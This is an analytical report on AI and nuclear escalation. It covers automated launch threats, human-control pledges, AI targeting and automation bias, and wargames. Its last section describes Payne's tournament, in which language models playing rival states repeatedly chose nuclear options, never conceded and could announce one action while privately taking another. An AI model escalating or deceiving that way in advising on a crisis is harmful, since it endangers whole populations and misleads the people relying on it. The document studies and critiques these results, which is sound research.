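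A threat like this is normally hard to believe. If NATO ignored it, Russia's leader would have to either back down or start a nuclear war that would gain him nothing and probably destroy Russia. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver knows that only one of them can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer works the same way, by removing the leader's ability to back down. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, writes that a computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

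A little algebra shows how the commitment works and where it might fail. Let V be what the target gains by resisting and L what it would lose in a nuclear strike. Let p be the chance of a strike if the target crosses the line, and q the chance of a strike if it does not. The target does better to resist if

V > (p − q) × L.

When a person has to decide whether to launch, p is small, for the reason just given. Automation raises p, which makes resistance less attractive. But a machine that might go off by mistake also raises q, and a danger the target cannot avoid by complying gives it no reason to comply. An automated threat therefore works only if the target believes the machine will fire if the target resists, and only then.

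The commitment is also incomplete, because someone has to build the system and turn it on. A leader who would not start a nuclear war might not do that either, or might keep a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz accept this, but argue that the target only needs to think the system might be real. They suggest that a government could make the system more believable with a public test, or with public or private statements.

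### The Estonia experiment

No government has made such a threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

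The researchers then varied who would carry out the threat. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he had announced that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

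Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft, which measured how credible they found the threat. They also reported how much they would support Britain joining such an attack, which measured their willingness to resist.

The first survey, in September 2023, gave each of 800 members of the public one of two versions to read. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher. They were also more opposed to crossing Putin's line, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of those who read the version in which he kept control. Support for crossing it was still between 42% and 47% in both versions.

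The second survey, in February 2024, covered about 1,060 members of the public. The researchers removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override and the original wording could have exaggerated the effect. Automation again made the threat more credible. Willingness to resist also fell, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The third survey, in October 2024, covered 117 members of parliament. Because the sample was so small, the researchers showed every MP both versions, in random order. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they did not find the automated threat more credible, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases.

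Only the first survey clearly produced both effects. In the second, the public found the automated threat more credible but was not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not find the threat more credible, which does not fit well with the theory that people back down because the threat has become more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented automated launch system would make retreat easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey tested neither. Showing people both versions also makes a study's purpose easier to guess, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this seldom distorts results.

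Another reason for doubt is that the two threats had different triggers. Putin's own threat concerned the use of missiles or aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, while the automated system would also respond to the mere deployment of strike aircraft. Some participants may have thought the automated threat more likely to end in a launch because its trigger was broader.

The results on accidents are the most puzzling. In the first survey, automation raised by just over 13 points the estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. In the algebra above, p and q rose by nearly the same amount, so the reason to comply should hardly have changed. Yet people became less willing to resist. They may have assumed that backing down would end the crisis and get the machine switched off. Or they may have recoiled from a situation that felt out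 of control, which is close to what Schwartz and Horowitz suggest. The MPs did not think automation increased the risk of accidents.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to work against Russia by making the British public feel more threatened, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. They found no significant change in any of these, perhaps because any nuclear threat already produces strong reactions. A leader might therefore conclude that automation brings some advantage with little political downside. But the study measured only how the targets of a threat respond, not whether a leader would accept the danger to his own country.

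### Why leaders might refuse

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, argues that no government would let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It gives technical, legal, political and military reasons, some of which would hold up better than others as AI improves.

The technical reasons are that there is no data from nuclear wars to train a model on, and that an enemy could manipulate the data a model receives. Both reasons could weaken. Models may learn to reason well about situations absent from their training data, and engineers may make them harder to deceive, though that work has been slow. The lack of training data matters even less for a system like Perimeter, which follows fixed rules and needs no training. Enemy manipulation would remain a problem for any system that relies on sensors.

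Laws and agreements do not depend on technology, but the essay admits that governments can change or ignore them. It relies most on the political argument that leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party. In a democracy, the public would object. The essay cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

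A leader's attachment to power is the most durable of these reasons, more so than public distrust, which could fade if AI's reputation improved. It is persuasive when the leader expects to be alive and in command, but much less so for a dead hand, which takes no power from a leader until he is dead or cut off. Soviet leaders held power as tightly as any, yet they approved Perimeter. Concentrating authority in one person can even strengthen the case for a backup, because an enemy then has to kill or isolate only that person to prevent a launch.

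The military reason is that AI's main strength, speeding up the finding and striking of targets, is of little use to nuclear forces. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, and AI helped them find and track moving targets. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen beforehand. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about ordinary procurement, but a government would probably not advertise a secret launch system.

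Better AI would not change the nature of nuclear targets, but faster missiles could increase the need for speed. The essay warns that hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. Lowther and McGiffin start from much the same premise and conclude that a machine should respond, while the essay concludes that governments should limit the weapons. If they don't, the pressure for automation will grow, whatever leaders feel about their authority.

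The evidence suggests that a leader is unlikely to give a computer everyday authority to start a nuclear war. A system that acts only if the leadership disappears is much more plausible, since one government has already built most of it. An automated threat like the one in the Estonia survey falls between the two in plausibility. It would require a leader who was willing to take an enormous risk to win a confrontation and could persuade others that he had taken it.

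### What governments have promised

American officials began to consider a formal promise only recently. Chris McGuire recalled on ChinaTalk that when he suggested one at the White House in mid-2021, Pentagon officials found the idea strange. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Britain and France later made similar commitments.

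The promises since then differ in what they cover and in who has accepted them.

| Commitment | What it rules out | Who has accepted it | Force and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Loss of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China | Political statement; no inspections |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | AI that weakens nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a president's decision | United States | Statement of policy in law; Congress can question officials |
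| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems without human control and oversight | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Not legally binding; voluntary reports |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Major military operations without human involvement, in the American account | United States and China | No known published text; no known means of checking |

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence into their separate accounts of a meeting. He still counted it as a success, since China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy. The shared sentence is narrower than the American promise of 2022, which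 also covers actions that inform the president's decision. It does not restrict warning software or AI advisers, provided a person makes the final choice.

Section 1638 turned the principle into American law a month later. It is a statement of policy, so it works more as an instruction to the government than as a prohibition a court would enforce. A later Congress could repeal it, and it doesn't bind other countries.

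The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), goes further by demanding human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

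Three of the opponents, the United States, Britain and France, had already promised much of what the resolution calls for. In an analysis for RSIS, a research school in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani report that the three objected because the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had. Pakistan complained that the text did not cover risks beyond the command system or account for differences in how states manage their forces. These objections concern the breadth of the text and the place for discussing it, and are not a defence of automated launch. India has since moved closer to the resolution's central principle. In October 2026 its delegate told a UN debate that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop"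 AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

The newest understanding is also the vaguest. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and met in Shenzhen two months later, on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general. Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control.

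Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it, and nobody has defined "major". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### What the promises leave open

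None of these texts clearly forbids a dead hand. A president who switched on such a system in a crisis could argue that a human had made the decision, only earlier and with conditions attached. That argument is even stronger for Perimeter, because officers in a bunker would fire the rockets. To rule out such systems, governments would have to promise not to approve any launch in advance and to have a person decide on each one after seeing the evidence for it.

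Decisions later in a war are another gap. McGuire insisted that a human must decide on the first nuclear use, but he expected that "all bets are off" afterward and that AI might make many decisions, possibly including some on further launches. Vaddi, speculating about the next 30 years, described a president who approves a general plan of attack and autonomous weapons that then find and strike the individual targets. The United States has no nuclear weapons of this kind. Whether such a plan would keep the promise depends on whether "the decision to use nuclear weapons" means one decision or many.

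A human decision may also be human in name only if the person approves whatever the system recommends because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it.

Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no public commitment to human control like those of the United States, China, Britain and France. Russia's is the most important missing commitment because it has the only launch system of this type that outsiders know of.

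It would be hard to check whether governments that have made the promise are keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a launch system that requires human approval may look identical from outside to one that doesn't, and a programmer could remove the approval step after the inspectors had left. Vaddi pointed out that each country would need to understand how the other is bringing AI into its armed forces to give the Biden–Xi statement substance, and both keep this secret.

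How hard it is to detect a broken promise depends on why the state broke it. A government that automated its weapons to coerce an opponent would have to reveal it, because a secret threat cannot make anyone back down. The breach would be obvious, though others might struggle to tell a real system from a bluff. A government that only wanted to be sure of retaliation could keep its system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

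## How could algorithms push a crisis toward nuclear use while humans still decide?

A promise of human control applies to the final decision on whether to launch. Before that, software can affect what a leader believes, how much time the leader has to decide and what the other side fears. Staff may approve a machine's output without checking it. Conventional forces may fight too fast for anyone to follow. A government may think that an enemy could find and destroy its nuclear weapons. Each side may be unsure what the other's AI can do. None of this has led to a nuclear attack, so the evidence comes from experiments, wargames and conventional war.

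### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a Washington Institute analysis by American Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. They relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and recommends targets. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

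Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that coordinating targeting across the Middle East took hours instead of weeks. The two figures probably describe different steps, and the second is a better guide to the whole process. The software also saves labour. In an earlier Army trial, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

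It is less clear how much of the war's pace was due to AI. Stanley's office runs the software and was asking Congress to support its expansion. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

People still approved the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise calls it a misunderstanding that machines had replaced human judgement. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. No one person had to review them all, and planners had prepared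 many before the war, but checking that many targets carefully would still take a large staff, and the software is attractive because it reduces the number of people needed.

On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor summarises press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so AI's part in the error remains unproven.

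The war offers little evidence about nuclear use because Iran had no nuclear weapons. American planners did not have to worry that a strike on a radar or command post would look like the start of a nuclear attack, and Iran's leaders had no nuclear forces to lose. The war shows that AI can help a military hit many more targets with fewer people, but not how a nuclear-armed opponent would react to such an attack.

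### Approving without checking

A warning or targeting system can produce more assessments than its operators can examine. If most turn out to be right, the operators may start approving whatever looks plausible. An error they approve then moves up the chain of command, and the next officer has less reason to question it because a person has already approved it. Shared software makes such errors harder to catch. Stanley described Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the front-line operator to the president. If the president asked a general to confirm an assessment, the general might rely on the same system to answer.

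*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a machine could change people's minds. Participants in a simulated drone war saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

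When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3% of cases in an online version with 423. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after the robot had disagreed. Online it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than tossing a coin. (A random adviser who contradicts people who are usually right will usually be wrong.)

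Participants could take as long as they liked over the final image, so haste does not explain the result. They were unsure of their memory, and they never learned whether an answer had been correct. An officer assessing a missile warning would also be unsure, and might not learn whether the warning was real until the warheads were due. But the participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble how militaries identify targets.

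Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for civilians. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which suggests they were considering its reliability.

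This is the best evidence that training can reduce automation bias, but it has two weaknesses. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, against 77% for the cadets. The researchers adjusted for this, but people who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice. Everyone also made their own identification before seeing the AI's answer. An officer who sees that answer first has no earlier judgement to stick to, so errors could be more common in practice.

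Training would also have to go beyond a brief introduction. The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had analysed. People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The AI's advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake, but the pattern suggests that a little familiarity can increase reliance on AI.

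The strongest objection is that people often trust machines too little. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down, killing 290 people. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often distrusted a robot's moral advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. The cadets and civilians also ignored correct advice from the AI far more often than they followed wrong advice, but that count appears to include people who already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to change.

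Militaries have trusted automation both too much and too little. In 2003, faulty automatic identification contributed to two accidents in which American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft, killing three people. Which error is more likely in a nuclear crisis may depend on how accurate the software has become. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people more often trust automation too much when it is consistently accurate. Operators of a warning system that had been right for years would have little practice in catching a false alarm.

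### Fighting faster than staffs can follow

Automated systems can also cause trouble by reacting to each other. American regulators who investigated the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 traced it partly to a program that was selling a very large number of futures contracts, and that sold faster as trading volume rose. High-speed traders' computers bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume further. The programs were following their rules, but together they produced a collapse that nobody intended.

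An automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange stopped the fall, and buyers returned. Regulators later added circuit breakers for individual stocks, which halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

Two militaries could get into a similar loop. One side's air defences start tracking the other's drones. The other side's software treats the tracking as preparation to fire and recommends destroying the radar. An officer approves, and the first side's software then recommends hitting the base that launched the strike. Each approval may be reasonable given what that officer can see. But no authority can stop both militaries the way an exchange can halt trading, and a side that pauses alone lets its opponent keep firing unopposed.

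The loop becomes a nuclear danger when conventional strikes hit systems that nuclear forces also use. A radar that guides air defences may also detect nuclear missiles, and a satellite may carry both ordinary military messages and launch orders. An attacker may strike the radar to protect its aircraft, while the defender sees itself losing its warning of a nuclear attack. During the Iran war, Cooper praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to the defence news site DefenseScoop. Against a nuclear power, that speed could be dangerous because it could leave the enemy no time to work out that the attack is limited.

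The pace would also make diplomacy harder. Johnson (2023) argues in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that leaders in a crisis need to show resolve and restraint at the same time, and that this subtle message gets lost when everyone is rushing. AI Frontiers points out that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous options came up in the first days, and Kennedy's group had time to drop them.

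However, fast targeting does not force leaders to make political decisions equally fast. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April 2026 even after a campaign of hundreds of strikes a day, although fighting later resumed. Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear states already plan for conventional wars that quickly go badly.

Strikes on nuclear-related systems don't always provoke a nuclear response. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed several nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. These cases are only partly reassuring, because the attacks were isolated and Russia knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow them with. A hundred such strikes in one night by the United States or China would be much harder to interpret.

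### Fear of losing the deterrent

A state with a secure second-strike capability, meaning that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, does not need to rush to use its weapons in a crisis. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide this security mainly because they are hard to find. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, warned that AI could weaken this security by combining data from the growing number of cameras and sensors to predict where these weapons are. AI could then make nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapons. A government that expected to lose its missiles might launch on warning, give officers advance authority to fire, or strike first. An opponent that saw these preparations would also have reason to act quickly.

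Their argument is partly about perception. A state can feel threatened if it seriously suspects that an enemy can track its missiles, even without proof.

The technology for finding mobile missiles has advanced, but the Iran war shows that it still has large gaps. American drones hunted launchers for weeks with the help of AI. The launchers were hard to eliminate because Iran had spread them across the country and kept moving them between sites, according to Western intelligence assessments described in The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*. In November, American officials believed that Iran still had up to 2,500 missiles and said that the exact number was hard to track, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. That is not the number Iran could fire at once, since many stored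 missiles are of little use without launchers. But a nuclear attacker would need far better results within minutes.

As Horowitz points out, an attacker needs more than a launcher's location. It has to track every launcher at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. Suppose it had a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, with each result independent of the others. It would have only about an 8% chance of destroying them all, and on average two or three would survive. With ten launchers, the chance of destroying them all would be about 60%. Better tracking therefore threatens small nuclear arsenals much sooner than large ones.

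Submarines are harder still to track. Horowitz describes how a navy might place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use algorithms to decide where to search. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, set out to collect ocean data and train algorithms to track better than people can. But underwater drones have little room for batteries, underwater communication is slow and limited, and covering enough ocean would take a huge number of sensors. Better algorithms would not remove these limits. No government has publicly shown that it can follow an opponent's whole submarine force, although a government that could do so would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

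There is therefore still little physical reason to think a disarming strike would work against a state with several submarines at sea. There is more reason to think leaders might fear one, and the Iran war may have added to that fear. On the first day, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran had prepared by naming replacements for senior commanders and spreading decision-making across the country, The Spokesman-Review reports. That is sensible for a conventional army, but a nuclear state that copied it could end up with more people able to order a launch, each with less information.

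### Not knowing what the rival's AI can do

According to AI Frontiers, governments have no good way to measure how well an opponent's software will perform in war. A leader might overestimate the other side's AI and strike early out of fear, or underestimate it and take risks.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes wargames run in early 2023 to test this. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups, whose briefings differed in only one item of intelligence. One group knew how far Purple had adopted AI compared with Green. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how much it had or how it used it. The players did not know that Purple's moves were fixed in advance and would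 escalate whatever the players did.

In the opening crisis, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. Players who knew about Purple's AI did not differ significantly from those who didn't in their mix of options or the average severity of their choices. More than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and none relied on only one. Players who knew about the AI picked the mildest options ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Mid-level options made up 36% of their choices and 60% of the other group's, whose players appeared to be probing Purple to find out what it could do.

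Purple then fired cruise missiles at two Orange bases, killing as many as 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. The players chose which part of Purple's military network to attack in response. Those who knew about Purple's AI leaned toward the systems that supported Purple's decisions, hoping to slow the crisis down. Those who did not know preferred weapons, because they could be more confident of the effect. This difference in targets was not statistically significant. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms giving worse advice based on outdated information.

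In the last round, Purple attacked Green's airfields, intelligence satellites and main early-warning radars with conventional weapons, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back. The groups' responses now differed significantly. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left a way out of the conflict. Those who did not know hit harder with conventional weapons because they thought a strong blow would end the fighting. But the groups rated the risk of nuclear escalation similarly on a six-point scale.

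CSIS concludes that AI does not create risks on its own and may be as likely to calm a crisis as to inflame it. Its games are too limited to support that conclusion. With only 29 players, they could easily have missed a real difference. Every player faced a rival with AI, so the games cannot show how much AI added to the danger. Players only read about the rival's AI in a briefing. They did not use AI tools themselves, fight at machine speed or see a false recommendation. The clearest result is that experienced players responded more forcefully when they did not know the rival's AI capabilities, but it comes from a single small experiment.

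The players also discussed whether Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations for war. They thought this was a real danger but sent the flights anyway because they wanted the information. CSIS suggests that a trained model would probably not make this mistake, since wars are rare in its data and surveillance is common. But designers may deliberately make a warning system more sensitive, because one that almost never predicts war is of little use. The Soviet RYAN programme shows how fear can influence such choices.

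### Could uncertainty make leaders more careful?

Leaders who do not trust their own systems, or who cannot predict the other side's, might back away from a confrontation sooner. Johnson bases one reason on another of Thomas Schelling's ideas, that states in a crisis compete by letting the danger of accidental war grow until one gives in. Leaders usually lose prestige by giving in, but if the danger comes from machines that neither side's leader fully controls, retreating may look less like surrender and more like common sense. Johnson still believes that the added risk of accidents outweighs any benefit, though he acknowledges that arguments on this subject rest mostly on deduction.

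Another reason for optimism, according to Horowitz, is that militaries want their weapons to work, so the known faults of AI should make them careful about where they use it. He expects trust in new technology to start too high, fall too low and eventually become realistic. But too little trust is also dangerous, because an officer who distrusts the software may ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false.

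In the first round of the CSIS games, the players who knew least about Purple's AI put more effort into diplomatic contact and were willing to slow operations to make room for it. After the large attacks, the same group chose the heavier response. This suggests that uncertainty may encourage caution while leaders can still avoid a war, but encourage force once they believe it has begun, when nuclear use is most likely.

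### A hypothetical crisis, step by step

Two hypothetical nuclear powers, Northland and Southland, are in a dispute over an island. Southland keeps its nuclear missiles on 40 trucks and has no missile submarines. Northland uses AI to recommend targets, and Southland uses it to combine warning data. Southland does not know whether Northland can track the trucks. A person makes every decision in the table.

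| Time | Who decides | The decision | What that person can no longer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | Northland intelligence analyst | Accepts the software's label for some trucks leaving their base: "preparing to fire". They are actually going into hiding as a precaution. | The images behind the label, because 200 other assessments are waiting |
| Day 2, 22:10 | Southland air-defence officer | Allows the system to shoot down drones approaching the coast | Whether the drones are armed or only watching, because they are 90 seconds away |
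| Day 2, 22:40 | Northland strike commander | Approves 60 targets in reply, including an air-defence radar | What else each target does. This radar also provides nuclear early warning. |
| Day 2, 23:05 | Southland warning officer | Reports that an attack on the nuclear forces may have begun | The software's estimate against the radar, which has been silent since the strike |
| Day 2, 23:20 | Southland missile commander | Sends out the remaining trucks, ready to fire | Whether Northland can follow them |
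| Day 2, 23:50 | Northland president | Approves a conventional strike on the trucks | Whether the trucks moved out of fear or to attack. The intelligence file says "preparing to fire". |
| Day 3, 00:15 | Southland leader | Must decide whether to use nuclear weapons before losing them | Whether the incoming missiles are conventional, and how many trucks will survive |

Much of what the computers report is accurate. The trucks did leave their base, the drones were approaching and the radar was part of Southland's air defences. The worst mistake is a label that an overworked analyst approved on the first morning. By the next night it has become established intelligence, and it makes Southland's frightened reaction look like preparation for an attack.

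The Southland leader might well still wait. If Southland had several submarines safely at sea, it would lose much less by waiting and would face little pressure to fire first. The Northland president could also refuse to attack the trucks, or telephone first, although a call that persuaded nobody would use up time.

A story with this many steps can seem more likely than it is. If each of the seven people independently had an even chance of making the dangerous choice, all seven would do so in only one of every 128 crises, on average. But the choices are linked, because the analyst's label also influences the president, and the loss of the radar affects both the warning officer and the Southland leader. The true chance would therefore be higher than the result of multiplying the separate chances, by an amount that nobody knows how to estimate.

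## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

In the Northland and Southland story, software labelled trucks and proposed targets, but nobody asked it what to do next. A large language model (LLM) can give that kind of advice. There is no public record of an LLM advising a leader in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries in games and counted how often they choose nuclear weapons. The results range from never to almost every game, depending on the model and the game's setup.

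### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed of these experiments. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

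The two fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads, better technology and a cautious leader who fears looking weak. Beta has 347 warheads, a far larger army and a leader described as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Each game began with a written scenario, such as a test of an alliance, a race for mineral deposits or an expected nuclear attack.

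Every turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge both. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move and stated its confidence. In the decision phase, it announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The text from each phase became part of the input to the next, and the model had to explain how its action fitted its forecast.

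Both sides moved at the same time, and then each saw the other's announcement and action. The models received a record of the opponent's last five turns, and major deceptions remained visible for longer.

Payne adapted the models' 30 options from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The remaining ten were nuclear, and ranged from alerts and threats through limited strikes on military targets to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only the descriptions.

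He also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even an alert, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident was told about it.

### How far the models went

The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. Each has 14 results, because its game against itself counts twice.

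| Model | Nuclear alert or more | Tactical use or more | Threat against cities or more | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three all-out attacks, two of which came from the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below the top, in one game and a series of tactical strikes, three steps below the top, in another. The rule raised both choices to an all-out attack. Only Gemini chose an all-out attack deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose brief included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction."

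No model chose any of the eight concessions, though a model that was losing might reduce the violence. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of all choices.

The figure in most headlines was 95%, the share of games with tactical nuclear use according to a King's College London press release. The paper also gives that figure, which fits the table if it means that at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use in 20 of the 21 games. But it may overstate how often anyone fired a weapon, because Payne counted every choice scored at 450 or above as tactical use, and two of those choices, scored at 850 and 950, are threats against cities. By his account, models made such threats three times without the nuclear threshold having been crossed, so the overcount is probably small.

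Another widely reported figure, that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, is wrong. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported it, and Payne made the same mistake in his own summary for the university, *Shall we play a game?* (2026). In the paper, the 25% covers 268 nuclear moves of every kind, most of them alerts and threats. After moves at or above the level of tactical use, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time according to the main text, and 14% (four cases in 28) according to an appendix. By either figure, nuclear use looks even less effective at frightening an opponent into retreat than was reported.

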